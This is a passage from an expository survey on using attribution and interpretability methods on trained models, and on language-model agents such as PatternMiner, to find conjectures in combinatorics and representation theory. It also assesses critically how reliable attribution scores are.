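He and colleagues then turned to type D̃, for which they knew of no such description. A quiver of type D̃ can have two cores of the kind found in type D, one from each fork, with a type A piece between them, but the cores can also merge. For example, the smallest quiver of type D̃ has arrows from $a$ and $b$ to $c$ and from $c$ to $d$ and $e$. Mutating at $c$ adds four arrows, from each of $a$ and $b$ to each of $d$ and $e$, and reverses the original four. Four triangles now meet at $c$, and we cannot divide them into two separate cores.

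A full description must list all the possible forms, and edge scores for one quiver at a time do not provide that list. He and colleagues therefore also studied the network's hidden activations, the numbers it computes for each quiver before giving an answer. They used principal component analysis, which finds the directions in which these numbers vary most, and clustering, which groups quivers with similar numbers. They worked out the families for the theorem by examining the quivers in the groups.

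The proof had to cover quivers of every size. It had to show that the list of families is complete, by checking that every mutation of a listed quiver gives another listed quiver. It also had to show that every listed quiver can be mutated back to the original forked path, since otherwise the list might include quivers of another type. Both arguments concern all possible mutations, and neither the edge scores nor the clusters can replace them.

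In the first version of their paper, from November 2024, He and colleagues presented the theorem as new. The final version, published in the proceedings of the 2025 International Conference on Machine Learning, acknowledges that Thilo Henrich had proved the result in 2011. The earlier proof makes the project a better test of the method, because the researchers reached a correct answer without knowing that it had already been found.

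### How much weight a rediscovery can bear

If the right answer is known, we can see when the scores are wrong. The gradients for $\nu$ were almost exactly right, while the low score for the weight multiplicity was misleading. These are useful findings about attribution even though the researchers knew the answers, because nobody adjusted the numbers to fit them. (*PatternMiner* recovered known inequalities from feature importance in a similar way.)

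It is much harder to judge whether the researchers would have found the result without already knowing it. Because they knew the formula, they could change the inputs, the examples and the fitting method until it appeared. In the dimension study, the error gave some guidance, falling from 0.65 to 0.13 as the models approached the formula. But on an open problem, nobody could be sure that 0.46 should be one half, or that $\ell(yx)$ belonged among the candidates.

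Schremmer says the method could have dramatically accelerated past research. Early lectures on these varieties date from 1996, and the general formula from 2012. A regression might have shortened the last step, choosing among a few plausible lengths. It would have helped less with the earlier work that made those lengths seem plausible, including the decision to split $w$ into $x$, $m$ and $y$.

The type D̃ result is stronger evidence, because the researchers could not steer towards an answer they did not know, although they knew from the theorems on types A and D what kind of answer to expect. A similar test for the dimension formula would be to remove $\ell(yx)$ and the inversions of $yx$ from the inputs, and ask someone unfamiliar with the formula whether the remaining scores would lead them to combine $x$ and $y$.

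## Automated attribution by language-model agents

In the projects described so far, people chose the examples, trained the model and decided what its scores meant. In *PatternMiner*, Michael Ruofan Zeng and colleagues give these jobs to a language model. Their system, also called PatternMiner, is a set of written instructions for a coding agent, a language model that can write and run programs. A user supplies a broad mathematical objective and a budget. The agent then follows a loop much like the one Davies and colleagues described in 2021, with a few changes. It chooses the prediction task itself and compares each conjecture with the literature. To interpret a model, it uses feature importance for trees and internal activations for networks. Counterexamples can lead to a revised conjecture, and they can also be added to the training data for the next model. The agent may attempt a proof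 at any point, and another run of the language model, acting as a hostile reviewer, then looks for errors.

Zeng and colleagues tried the system on five problems from a survey that the combinatorialist Richard Stanley published in 2000. In four of them, the goal is to find what a certain family of non-negative whole numbers counts, and in the fifth, it is to determine whether certain coefficients can be negative. In about 200 sessions, the agents proved new theorems related to all the problems except the one on Kronecker coefficients, about which they proved nothing new and substantial. However, that problem is the clearest example of how an agent gets from attribution to a conjecture.

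### One cycle with the Kronecker coefficients

A partition of $n$ is a way of writing $n$ as a sum of positive whole numbers, largest first, so $(2,1)$ is a partition of 3. Each partition of $n$ labels one irreducible representation of the symmetric group $S_n$. The product of two of these representations splits into irreducible representations, and the Kronecker coefficient $g_{\lambda,\mu,\nu}$ is the number of times the representation for $\nu$ appears in the product of those for $\lambda$ and $\mu$. For $n=3$, the product of $(2,1)$ with itself contains $(3)$, $(2,1)$ and $(1,1,1)$ once each, so these three coefficients are all 1.

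*Interpretable Machine Learning for Kronecker Coefficients* (Butbaia, Lee and Ruehle, 2025) explains that mathematicians have looked for a general counting rule for these coefficients since 1938. Even deciding whether a coefficient is zero is NP-hard, so probably no fast method works in every case.

PatternMiner's agent trained models to predict, from the parts of the three partitions, whether the coefficient is zero. The training set contained all 1,095 unordered triples for $n$ from 3 to 7, and the test set all 6,984 triples for $n=8$ and 9. Logistic regression was right for 78% of the test triples. Gradient-boosted trees, which sum the outputs of many small decision trees, were right for 89%.

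The trees' feature importance fell mainly on the largest part of each partition. This led the agent to a known condition, due to Francis Murnaghan. If $g_{\lambda,\mu,\nu}$ is positive, then

$$n-\lambda_1 \le (n-\mu_1)+(n-\nu_1),$$

and the same holds when the three partitions exchange roles. For $(1,1,1)$, $(3)$ and $(2,1)$, the three quantities are 2, 0 and 1. Since 2 is greater than $0+1$, the coefficient must be zero. The inequalities excluded 1,479 triples with $n$ up to 9, and the coefficient was zero for all of them.

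The feature importance scores pointed to $\lambda_1$, $\mu_1$ and $\nu_1$, but they were not enough to derive the inequality, since they gave no reason to subtract these values from $n$ or to compare one difference with the sum of the other two. The agent arrived at the inequality by comparing the scores with published results. Lackenby and Juhász had similarly needed to get from three salient numbers to a formula, but they had no published formula to look up.

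The agent next examined zeros that Murnaghan's inequalities do not explain. The trees had correctly identified 1,145 of these in the test set, and the first and second parts of their partitions suggested extending the inequalities by replacing $n-\lambda_1$ with $n-\lambda_1-\lambda_2$. This extension is false, since 1,344 of the 4,014 triples it excluded had positive coefficients. The smallest counterexample is $(1,1,1)$, $(2,1)$, $(2,1)$, where the new quantities are 1, 0 and 0 but the coefficient is 1. This triple was already in the training data, so checking the smallest cases would have been enough to reject the extension.

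Many of the correctly predicted zeros involved hooks, which are partitions such as $(4,1,1)$ with at most one part larger than 1. The agent trained further models to predict whether the coefficient is at most 1 or at most 2, and these led it to a 2001 theorem by Mercedes Rosas that the coefficient is at most 2 whenever two of the partitions are hooks. A later model's predictions were consistent with this bound on all 5,236 test triples to which it applies. But when the agent removed the triples that Rosas's bounds cover and retrained, the accuracy for "at most 2" was only 60%, compared with 53% for always giving the more common answer. The low accuracy may be partly because only 348 training triples remained.

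The 17 sessions also produced one pattern that may be new. Triples of partitions tend to have a larger coefficient when they have more distinct part sizes, counted separately in each partition and then added together. Among pairs of triples whose totals differed by at least 4, this pattern gave the wrong order for 0.44% at $n=10$ and 11, and for 1.41% at $n=15$. When the totals differed by 1, the error rates were 19% and 25%, respectively. The error rates rose with $n$ for every size of difference, so the pattern may weaken for larger partitions.

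People had already applied attribution to the same question. *Machine-Learning Kronecker Coefficients* (2023) reported about 98% accuracy in predicting which coefficients are zero and named attribution as the next step towards conjectures. Butbaia and colleagues then used gradient saliency on networks that received each partition as a list of $n$ numbers, padded with zeros. The first few and last few entries scored highest, and a network given only the first three and last three was about as accurate as one given the full list. A Kolmogorov–Arnold network relied mostly on the first half of each list. Networks given either selection reached about 85% accuracy, because each selection largely determines the remaining entries. Butbaia and colleagues got their explicit formulas from a different quantity, a single number they computed for each partition.

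### Reading an algorithm from a small transformer

Attribution scores for the inputs are of little use when every input matters. Huang, Jackson and Lee (2026) worked on such a problem in *Discovering a Zeta Map Algorithm on Dyck Paths via Mechanistic Interpretability* and looked inside the network instead. They interpreted it without an agent.

A Dyck path of size $n$ crosses an $n\times n$ grid from the bottom left corner to the top right in $n$ steps up and $n$ steps to the right, and never goes below the diagonal. We can write it as a string, with 1 for up and 0 for right. The zeta map turns each Dyck path into a Dyck path of the same size, and different paths give different results. Combinatorialists use it to explain why two formulas for the same family of polynomials agree.

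Several algorithms for the map already existed. One lists the number of whole squares between the path and the diagonal in each row, which for the path 110100 gives 0, 1, 1. Then, for $k=0,1,2,\dots$, it scans the list from left to right, writing 0 for every entry equal to $k-1$ and 1 for every entry equal to $k$. This gives 1, then 011, then 00, so the result is 101100. The software that Huang and colleagues used for their data follows a mirrored convention, which reverses the result and exchanges 0 and 1, giving 110010.

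The researchers trained transformers, the type of network behind language models, to compute the map. They then cut the network to one encoder layer and one decoder layer with a single attention head each, which still gave almost perfect results on paths of size 13. The encoder turns each step of the input path into a list of numbers. The decoder writes the output one step at a time, and its attention weights set how much it takes from each input position. These weights form a table showing which input positions the decoder uses for each output step.

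Three patterns recurred in these tables, all involving the level of a position. The level is the number of up-steps minus the number of right-steps up to that position.

- For the first output step, the weight was concentrated on positions at the highest levels.
- Up-steps received no weight.
- After putting weight on one right-step, the decoder often moved to the next position if that was also a right-step, which is one level lower.

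To test this reading, Huang and colleagues blocked the decoder's attention to up-steps, and its accuracy hardly fell. They also trained a linear probe, a simple model that predicts a quantity from a network's internal numbers, and it recovered the level with 84% accuracy.

From these patterns they built a new algorithm, which they call the scaffolding map. It uses peaks, which are up-steps followed directly by a right-step, and begins at the highest level that has one:

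1. Collect the peaks at the current level and any markers that earlier rounds have left.
2. Go through these positions from right to left and write down the step at each one.
3. Move every old marker on a right-step one place to the right, and every old marker on an up-step one place to the left. Delete a marker if it would land on the other kind of step or leave the path.
4. Place a new marker just to the right of each peak, and another just to its left if that position is also an up-step.
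5. Go down one level and repeat until the output is complete.

The peaks in 110100 are at positions 2 and 4, both at level 2, and reading them gives 11. The new markers are at positions 5, 3 and 1, which give 001. Only the marker at position 5 can then move. It moves to position 6, which gives 0. The output is 110010, which is correct. The proof shows that the groups written at each level, here 11, 001 and 0, always match those of the older algorithm in its mirrored form.

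Gradient saliency could not easily have led to this procedure. Average scores for the 26 input positions would not indicate the order in which to read them. A table of separate scores for every output step would mix two kinds of influence. Changing an up-step changes the level of every later position, so up-steps would probably score highly even though the decoder takes nothing from them directly. The level is also not an input. The probe could find it inside the network only because the researchers had thought to look for it.

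The network matches the algorithm only loosely. Huang and colleagues describe the network as using a "fuzzy" version of it and warn that training from another random start can produce a different internal solution. The finished algorithm also uses peaks, which are up-steps, although the decoder assigned no weight to up-steps.

### Did looking inside the model help the agent?

PatternMiner's agents ran similar tests in their work on Schubert structure constants, the subject of another of Stanley's problems. A flag is a nested sequence of spaces, such as a point on a line in a plane. A Schubert structure constant $c_{u,v}^w$ counts the flags that satisfy conditions set by three permutations $u$, $v$ and $w$. In one task, a transformer had to choose two consecutive values to swap in $v$ to make the constant positive. It chose correctly for 99.8% of the inputs in a separate test on permutations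 of ten numbers.

To find out which parts of this network mattered, the agents used activation patching, a form of attribution that scores internal components by replacing their outputs:

1. Take two inputs with different correct answers, a donor and a recipient.
2. Run the network on the donor and record the output of one component, such as an attention head.
3. Run the network on the recipient, put the recorded output in place of the component's own, and recompute everything that depends on it.
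4. Measure how far the prediction moves towards the donor's answers.

Unlike a derivative, patching measures the effect of a large change, and the replacement comes from a real example. Patching four of the network's 96 attention heads together raised the log-odds of the donor's answers by 15.7 on average, against 4.1 for random sets of four heads. That multiplies the odds by about seven million, compared with about 60. Although these four heads can strongly influence the answer, the network doesn't need them for most pairs. When the researchers set the heads' outputs to zero, the network still answered both inputs correctly in 215 of 249 test pairs, down from 248.

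Patching also showed that the network used the positions of values outside the pairs it could swap. A theorem from the same investigation explains why it needed them. Two inputs can agree on a long list of measurements at the candidate values and still share no valid answer, so no rule based on those measurements alone can give a valid answer for both.

Zeng and colleagues then tested whether such evidence helps an agent write a better mathematical rule. Two agents each had an hour to write an explicit rule for choosing a valid swap. Both received the same tools and the same 320 pairs of examples with the network's predictions. One also saw how the predictions changed when the outputs of individual attention heads were exchanged between the two inputs of a pair.

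| Result on unseen examples | Predictions only | Predictions and head swaps |
|---|---|---|
| Single inputs with a valid choice | 423 of 498 | 457 of 498 |
| Pairs with both choices valid | 174 of 249 | 214 of 249 |
| Success rate with related pairs grouped | 70.8% | 80.3% |

The second rule was clearly better on these pairs. It succeeded on 46 pairs where the first rule failed, and the first succeeded on only 6 where the second failed. But each condition had only one session, and two sessions with identical information might have differed as much. Both rules relied on a known set of inequalities for Schubert constants. The better rule added another known technique and a way to choose among the remaining candidates, and neither addition has an obvious connection to attention heads. The extra evidence may have helped the agent indirectly, or it may have happened to think of a better method.

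Other comparisons showed less benefit from training. In one, the agent applied a sparse autoencoder, a second network that rewrites a model's activations as a long list of features. Only a few features are active at a time, and each ideally matches a recognisable concept. The researchers measured how well the best of 1,024 such features separated zero constants from non-zero ones, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. It scored 0.9854, while the best of 1,024 random combinations of the same activations scored 0.9855. The information was already easy to read from the network's activations, and the autoencoder made it no easier. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) likewise found only modest gaps between fully trained autoencoders and versions with parts left frozen at random values.

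Zeng and colleagues also repeated their earlier searches for conditions that force a Schubert constant to be zero, this time without a model. A direct search through 37 features recovered the same known conditions that the agents had found through trained models. The direct search had an advantage in this comparison, because the list of features came from the earlier investigation.

### Where the conjectures came from

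To see how often each kind of step occurred, the researchers had a language model, Claude Opus 5.5, count five patterns in the records of the investigations.

| Pattern | Kronecker | Schubert | Character tables | Kazhdan–Lusztig | Immanants | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Turning a feature association into a condition | 3 | 4 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 11 |
| Following up unexplained examples | 3 | 9 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 13 |
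| Revising after a counterexample | 4 | 4 | 3 | 1 | 1 | 13 |
| Changing the question | 5 | 9 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 17 |
| Restricting to a smaller class | 1 | 5 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 10 |

The published total for the last row is 13, but its entries add up to 10. Attribution in the usual sense is in the first row, which accounts for 11 of the 64 steps. Changing the question was more common, and it depends more on judging which questions are worth asking than on having a trained model.

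The trained models contributed little to most of the new theorems. The theorem on immanants, which are relatives of the determinant, came from extending a known formula by symbolic calculation. The classifier for that problem addressed a different question. For the sums of rows in character tables, the agent proved a formula using known polynomials. Its trained model was meant to match each negative term with a different positive one, but it produced five clashes on the test data, compared with a median of four for random rules. In the Kazhdan–Lusztig study, the two best single-threshold rules failed on a withheld example. The agent then used algebra to narrow down where combinatorial invariance could fail among intervals of length 13. OpenAI's proof of the full conjecture has since superseded that result.

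One new theorem on Schubert constants has a closer link to model training. It concerns a test that keeps only some of the spaces in a flag and checks whether the remaining conditions can still hold. If they cannot, the constant is zero. The agent searched for zeros that this test misses and found examples that needed five, then six, then seven spaces. It did not check whether the sequence continued indefinitely. The researchers then directed it towards a construction that works for permutations of every size from five upwards. The resulting theorem shows that no fixed number of spaces is enough to detect every zero.

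This search began with "hard negatives", zeros that pass all the conditions known so far, which the agent collected for training. When Zeng and colleagues left out this collection step, the investigation ended with six isolated examples and no general construction. The human guidance also differed between the two runs, so the step may not fully explain the difference in results.

The researchers list three recurring failures. One was collecting ever larger examples, and another was reading the literature carelessly. Papers often state their assumptions at the start of a section, far from the theorem, and an agent working on Kronecker coefficients misapplied a published theorem after missing some of its conditions. The third was interpretation that produced nothing useful, because the pattern either could not be stated concisely or was already known. An agent also trained a classifier whose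 answer depended on the order of $u$ and $v$, although exchanging them never changes a Schubert constant.

### Abundant proofs and scarce conjectures

The case for a system like PatternMiner depends partly on developments in the rest of mathematics. Understanding AI's *Mathematicians are grappling with the possibility that AI might eclipse them* describes how AI systems settled several well-known open problems in 2026, including Erdős's unit distance conjecture and the Jacobian conjecture in higher dimensions. In those cases, the system had only to prove or refute an existing statement.

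Terence Tao's *Mathematics in the age of AI* (2026) gives more systematic evidence from First Proof, a project that tests AI systems on research problems whose solutions have never appeared online. Seven of the ten problems in its second batch received an acceptable solution from at least one of four systems, at a cost of tens to hundreds of dollars per problem. *Continual Graph Memory and Community Infrastructure for AI-Assisted Mathematical Discovery* (Jiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) later reported full solutions to nine of the ten and a partial solution to the other, as judged by AI models.

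Tao expects mathematical proofs to go from scarce to abundant. Zeng and colleagues infer that conjectures will then be scarce, making it more important to find good ones at scale. In *What Remains Human in Mathematics in the Age of AI*, Moradifam (2026) makes the milder claim that asking good questions may come to matter as much as answering them.

Tao argues that expert attention is the scarce resource, because proofs will pile up faster than people can check, explain and referee them and work them into textbooks. On this view, a machine that produces thousands of conjectures could worsen the shortage, because somebody has to decide which of them deserve attention.

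In a later comment, which Willison (2026) quoted in September, Tao warns that people are using up the stock of fruitful open problems in a "non-renewable fashion", and that even a rumour that someone is working on a problem can set off a rush of AI effort to solve it. Mathematicians may respond by keeping promising directions to themselves. New conjectures would help to refill the stock, but only if they are fruitful in Tao's sense, meaning that work on them also produces new techniques and questions. PatternMiner's pattern for the sizes of Kronecker coefficients is new and easy to test, but nobody yet knows whether we would learn anything from explaining it.

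### Could direct reasoning replace this route?

If language models can prove theorems directly, they may also be able to propose them without first training a small model. In the summer of 2026, Jacob Tsimerman, who won a Fields Medal that year, predicted that within a few years AI would produce new conjectures and definitions as well as proofs, according to *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026).

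*MECA* (Long, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses language-model agents that start from the literature or a broad open problem. Some agents propose partial arguments for or against a candidate statement, and others check them. The statement changes as the arguments succeed or fail, and each finished conjecture comes with a list of the steps already established and the gap that remains. A conjecture from MECA therefore has part of a proof behind it, while one from PatternMiner usually has computed examples. Halverson describes another alternative, in which a language model searches for a program instead of a set of weights. People can read the program directly, so attribution is unnecessary.

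Zeng and colleagues compared their system with direct reasoning by giving two language models, GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol, one 15-minute attempt each at all five problems. The models could write programs, but they could not train predictors or search online. They submitted 66 claims, and reviewing agents accepted the arguments for 53 of them.

The researchers conclude that the direct attempts mostly gave formulas for special cases, while PatternMiner tended to reach more general statements. That seems right for the Schubert constants. For the Kronecker coefficients, however, a direct attempt produced a counting rule for the case where one partition has two parts. The rule can be slow to use, but it is closer to what Stanley asked for than the bounds PatternMiner recovered in 17 sessions. For the row sums, a direct attempt found a counting method that covers every partition, but it also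 lacks an efficient test for which objects to count.

The resources also differed greatly. PatternMiner had dozens of sessions for most problems, access to the literature and occasional human guidance. Zeng and colleagues accept that these differences rule out a fair comparison.

They ran a better-matched test on the Schubert problem of finding zeros that need many spaces to detect. Two agents had the same data and tools and an hour each, but only one had instructions to train and use a small model. Both found examples that needed four, five and six spaces, in permutations of seven, eight and nine numbers. The agent without a small model took 438, 7,112 and 18,591 calculations to find them, and the other took 78, 784 and 2,953.

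The researchers chose this measure after seeing some of the results, and they again ran only one session per condition. If the reduction is real, training a model cut the resources the search used by a factor of between five and ten, but did not help it get further. That would matter most on problems where each example takes a lot of computation, but PatternMiner also needs many examples before it can train a model.

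## How reliable attribution was across the cases

The projects in the earlier sections differed in how they scored the inputs and in how carefully they checked the scores.

| Case | Attribution method | Inputs scored | Checks on the scores | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gauge group E6 | Factor analysis, linear weights | 76 | New models with the two selected inputs | Theorem, without one false part of the conjecture |
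| Knot volume | Relevance propagation | Values of the Jones polynomial | New networks with the selected inputs | Approximate formula, no proof |
| Knot signature | Gradient saliency | 12 | Ten retrainings; new network with the three selected inputs; other methods later | Theorem, after a false first conjecture |
| Bruhat intervals | Gradient saliency | Up to 362,880 nodes | Ten retrainings; several thresholds | Theorem and a stronger conjecture |
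| Affine Deligne–Lusztig varieties | Linear weights, gradient saliency | 46 for the gradients | Known formula; 100 trainings | Formula recovered; new bound found by counting |
| Quivers of type D̃ | PGExplainer | Edges of each quiver | Known theorem for type D; deleting high-scoring edges | Theorem that someone had already proved |
| e-positive graphs | Gradient saliency | 44 | Second network with fifteen inputs and a different loss | Two known results; further conjectures without proof |
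| Kronecker coefficients | Feature importance of trees | Parts of three partitions | Published theorems | Known inequalities recovered |

Several teams checked the selected inputs by training a new model on only those inputs, but a single run of this check can mislead. When SHI-Labs reran the knot experiment with three layers of four units, dropping every input except $\lambda$, $a$ and $b$ lowered the accuracy from 76.73% to 65.19%. With three layers of three units, the same change raised it from 66.33% to 74.93%. Dropping inputs cannot add information about a knot, so the rise must come from differences in training, and much of the fall probably does too.

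Outsiders have re-examined the knot signature more than any other case. cloud4scieng's *Explainable Deep Learning and Guiding Human Intuition with AI* (2022) describes a run on 243,000 knots in which Microsoft's automated machine-learning service chose the model, trained it and scored the inputs. The top three inputs were again $\lambda$, $a$ and $b$, though in a different order from the original. On the test knots, predicting the signature as half the natural slope gave a mean squared error of 0.86, compared with 0.37 for the fitted model. The model's lower error therefore came either from the other inputs or from a better formula for the same three.

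These checks mostly ask whether the selected inputs work. The original studies rarely looked for a different selection that would have worked equally well.

### Related inputs

Suppose every polyhedron in a dataset has only triangular faces. Each face then has three edges and each edge belongs to two faces, so $3F = 2E$. Together with Euler's formula, this gives

$$F = E - V + 2 = 2V - 4 = \tfrac23E.$$

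The octahedron has 6 vertices, 12 edges and 8 faces. The three expressions give $12-6+2$, $12-4$ and $24/3$, which are all 8.

Three networks that had learned these formulas would make identical predictions for every polyhedron in the dataset, but their derivatives with respect to $V$ and $E$ would be $(-1, 1)$, $(2, 0)$ and $(0, \tfrac23)$. Someone with the second network would conclude that edges are irrelevant, and someone with the third would conclude the same about vertices. Infinitely many other derivatives are possible, because $E - 3V + 6$ is zero for all these polyhedra. A network can add $c$ times this expression to $2V-4$ without changing any prediction, which makes its derivatives $(2-3c,\ c)$, or $(-298, 100)$ when $c = 100$.

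The training method determines which of these formulas the model learns. In a linear model, a slight penalty on the squares of the weights gives $0.2V + 0.6E - 0.4$, and a slight penalty on their absolute values gives $\tfrac23E$. Retraining from a new random start would produce the same weights each time, so scores can be perfectly stable without being the only correct ones. The other usual check would not reveal the problem either, because a new model trained on edges alone would make no errors.

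Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026), in *The Attribution Impossibility*, prove a general result about this. They consider three properties of a ranking:

- It is faithful if it agrees with the scores in each trained model.
- It is stable if it stays the same when the model is retrained.
- It is complete if it puts every pair of inputs in order.

When two inputs carry much the same information, good models may rank them in opposite orders. A stable and complete ranking can have only one order, so it is wrong about at least one of two models that disagree. The proof assumes only that two such models exist, and Caraker and colleagues checked it in Lean. They also surveyed 77 public datasets and found unstable rankings in 68% of them.

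The theorem holds for any number of inputs, so it applies directly to a table of a dozen invariants. Among the knot inputs, the injectivity radius and the length of a short geodesic overlap, so their order in the ranking means little. They may also have split a sensitivity that would have given either one a higher score alone. The cusp volume could similarly have replaced $b$.

Gradient-boosted trees, which PatternMiner's agent used for the Kronecker coefficients, can exaggerate differences between the scores of related inputs. Once a tree has used one of two related inputs, using the other reduces the remaining error by less. In an idealised model, Caraker and colleagues show that the favoured input's score is $1/(1-\rho^2)$ times the other's, where $\rho$ is the correlation between them. For $\rho = 0.9$ the factor is about 5.3, even if the two inputs are equally informative. The first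 and second parts of a partition are related because all the parts add up to $n$, so a low score for the second part is weak evidence that it doesn't matter.

Caraker and colleagues recommend averaging the scores over many retrained models and reporting a tie when the difference between two inputs' scores is small compared with its variation between runs. The ten retrainings of the knot network partly follow this advice, but ten may be too few. If two scores differ by 0.1 on average and the difference has a standard deviation of 0.3 between runs, their formula for the number of models needed gives $2.71 \times 0.3^2/0.1^2$, or about 25. Averaging also does not help when every run favours the same one of several correct formulas, as in the linear models of the polyhedra.

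### Units and spread

Dividing an input $x$ by a number $s$ gives a new input $u = x/s$. Since $x = su$, the chain rule gives

$$\frac{\partial f}{\partial u} = s\,\frac{\partial f}{\partial x}.$$

If $s$ is the standard deviation of $x$, the new derivative measures the effect of a typical change in that input, which makes scores for different inputs comparable. Dividing $x$ by the variance $s^2$ instead multiplies the derivative by another factor of $s$, which favours inputs with a wide spread.

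Davies and colleagues write that they divided by the variance. The scaling code in Google DeepMind's *mathematics_conjectures* is a better guide to what they did than the article's wording, because the notebooks there retrain both of their models from scratch by the same steps. If the code does use the variance, we can correct each score by dividing it by the standard deviation of its input, which would lower the score for $\lambda$ in particular.

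The retraining check and the agreement with other methods suggest that the choice of $\lambda$, $a$ and $b$ is reliable in either case. The order of the remaining nine is less reliable, including the ranking of the injectivity radius and the short geodesics as fourth and fifth.

Scale may have had a larger effect in the work on e-positive graphs. Aliniaeifard and Li noticed that the six highest-scoring inputs of their first network were all continuous quantities, and concluded that e-positivity depends more on continuous invariants than on discrete ones. They do not mention rescaling the inputs in their description of the training. Many of the discrete invariants are counts, which can be large. For example, a star with nine vertices has 56 claws, one for each choice of three of its eight outer vertices. But the transitivity of a graph, which measures how often two neighbours of a vertex are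 joined to each other, lies between 0 and 1.

Suppose a network's output is the number of claws divided by 56, plus the transitivity. Going from 0 to 56 claws changes the output by 1, and so does going from the lowest transitivity to the highest. But the derivative is about 0.018 with respect to the number of claws and 1 with respect to transitivity, so gradient saliency would rank transitivity far above the number of claws, even though the two contribute equally over these ranges.

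Aliniaeifard and Li take the scores to show that small changes in the continuous invariants have larger effects. That is true of the network, but a change of 1 is tiny for one of these inputs and covers the whole range of the other. Unless they rescaled the inputs, their conclusion about continuous invariants may come from the units. Their second network also gives reason to doubt it, because its top score went to the number of claws, which is a count rather than a continuous invariant.

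### Examples near the decision boundary

For a classifier trained with cross-entropy, let $z_k$ be the raw score for class $k$ and $p_k$ its probability, and let $y_k$ be 1 for the correct class and 0 for the others. The derivative of the loss is

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial x_i} = \sum_k (p_k - y_k)\,\frac{\partial z_k}{\partial x_i}.$$

When the network gives the correct class a probability near 1, every factor $p_k - y_k$ is close to zero, so the example adds almost nothing to the average. With two classes, the factor has size 0.001 when the network gives the correct class probability 0.999, and 0.5 when it gives each class probability 0.5. If the raw scores are equally sensitive to the input in both cases, the second example adds 500 times as much to the average as the first.

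We can estimate the effect for the knots, where the network was wrong 22% of the time. Suppose it gave the correct signature an average probability of 0.9 on the knots it got right and 0.3 on the others, with one neighbouring signature as the only serious alternative. The factors are then 0.1 and 0.7. If the sensitivities are equal, the misclassified knots supply

$$\frac{0.22 \times 0.7}{0.78 \times 0.1 + 0.22 \times 0.7} \approx 66\%$$

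of each score. The probabilities here are invented, but any similar choice would give the errors much more than their share.

This probably did little harm in the knot project, because the boundaries between neighbouring signatures are spread along the whole range of slopes, so knots near a boundary are fairly typical. The Bruhat intervals are more of a concern. Davis gives accuracies between 95.6% and 99% for the network that used the smaller subgraph. That network made so few errors that the nodes scoring above the 99th percentile may come mostly from a few difficult intervals. The excess of extremal reflections would then describe those intervals more than the whole dataset. This may have helped the researchers, since they wanted to understand the difficult polynomials.

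An alternative is to differentiate the gap between the two highest raw scores. The resulting gradient doesn't shrink as the network becomes more confident. It also avoids the problem that Srinivas and Fleuret found with raw scores, because adding the same function to every score doesn't change the gap.

### Inputs that matter only in places

Suppose a model's output is $x_1$ plus a term in $x_2$ that is zero except when $x_2$ is below 0.01, where its slope is 10. If both inputs are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the average derivative is 1 for $x_1$ and $0.01 \times 10 = 0.1$ for $x_2$. The second input therefore looks a tenth as important as the first, even though the output is ten times as sensitive to it when $x_2$ is below 0.01.

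Something like this may explain the puzzling result for the weight multiplicity in the study of affine Deligne–Lusztig varieties. It scored 0.02 or 0.03 on 2.0 million pairs but almost 0.3 on the 43,986 pairs with trivial $y$, which make up about 2.2% of the data. If a network used the multiplicity that strongly for those pairs and ignored it elsewhere, its average score would be $0.022 \times 0.3$, or less than 0.01. The low overall score is therefore compatible with strong local importance. (The two scores come from separately trained networks, so this is only a possible explanation.)

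The injectivity radius is a more extreme example. In the heavily twisted knots that disproved the first slope conjecture, the gap between $2\sigma$ and the slope grows in proportion to the number of twists $q$, while the injectivity radius shrinks like $1/q^2$. The gap therefore grows like $1/\sqrt{\text{inj}}$, which is a thousand times steeper at a radius of 0.0025 than at 0.25. But if almost no knots in the data have such a small radius, those few hardly change the average, and training has little effect on what the network computes for them.

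An input can also determine the output and still have a derivative of zero. cloud4scieng demonstrates this with a network of one unit whose output stops rising once its inputs are large enough. A function of the same kind is

$$f(x_1,x_2) = \min(1,\ 10x_1 + x_2).$$

At $(1,1)$ the output is 1 and small changes to either input have no effect, so gradient saliency gives both inputs a score of zero. Integrated gradients averages the derivative for each input along the straight line from a baseline, here $(0,0)$, to the example, and multiplies each average by the distance that input moved. The output rises only during the first eleventh of the path, so the scores are $10/11$ and $1/11$, which show that the first input mattered ten times as much as the second.

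The knot network used sigmoid units, whose S-shaped response flattens at both ends, so some derivatives could have been close to zero for knots with extreme measurements. Maps of the scores over different regions would show this, as would a list of the highest individual derivatives for each input alongside the average.

### Scores and the sampling distribution

Adding a cube to the data removes the ambiguity in the triangular polyhedra. The cube has 8 vertices, 12 edges and 6 faces. Euler's formula gives 6 faces, but $2V-4$ gives 12 and $\tfrac23E$ gives 8. Adding more polyhedra with triangular faces, however many, would not have helped, because they all satisfy the same extra relation.

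Williamson describes an experiment in which François Charton trained a transformer to compute the eigenvalues of symmetric matrices. When the training matrices had independent random entries, the network did badly on matrices with only positive eigenvalues. When Charton chose training matrices whose eigenvalues followed a distribution with more extreme values, the network did well on matrices with only positive eigenvalues, even though the training data contained none. The two networks had learned different functions, so there is no reason to expect their attributions to agree.

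A useful test would therefore compare the scores across several sampling distributions. Davies and colleagues had three collections of knots, but their chart shows one set of scores with error bars from retraining. Separate scores for the census, the random diagrams and the braids could have shown whether the injectivity radius mattered more among the braids. The comparison would have provided direct evidence about its role in the theorem and needed little new computation.

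### What general research on attribution adds

The best-known warning about saliency methods comes from image classification. In 2018 Julius Adebayo and colleagues replaced a network's trained weights with random ones and, in another test, trained a network on randomly shuffled labels. *Feature Attribution from First Principles* (Taimeskhanov and Garreau, 2025) summarises the result as showing that some methods produced explanations that depended on neither the model nor the data. Plain gradients did respond to the changes. The failure is partly specific to images, because a method that merely traces the edges of objects can look like a convincing explanation, whereas a bar chart of knot invariants has no such edges.

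The same tests are easy to apply to tabular data. One could shuffle the signatures among the knots, retrain the network and recompute the scores. Any ranking that persists must come from the inputs and the training method, since the shuffled data contain no relation to learn. The original account of the knot project includes no such comparison.

*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves a result about methods that are both complete and linear, and it covers tabular data as well as images. A method is complete in the paper's sense if the scores for an example add up to the difference between the model's output for that example and its average output over a baseline. It is linear if, whenever the output is a sum of functions that each depend on one input, every input gets the score its own function would get alone. Integrated gradients and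 SHAP, a popular method based on Shapley values, have both properties.

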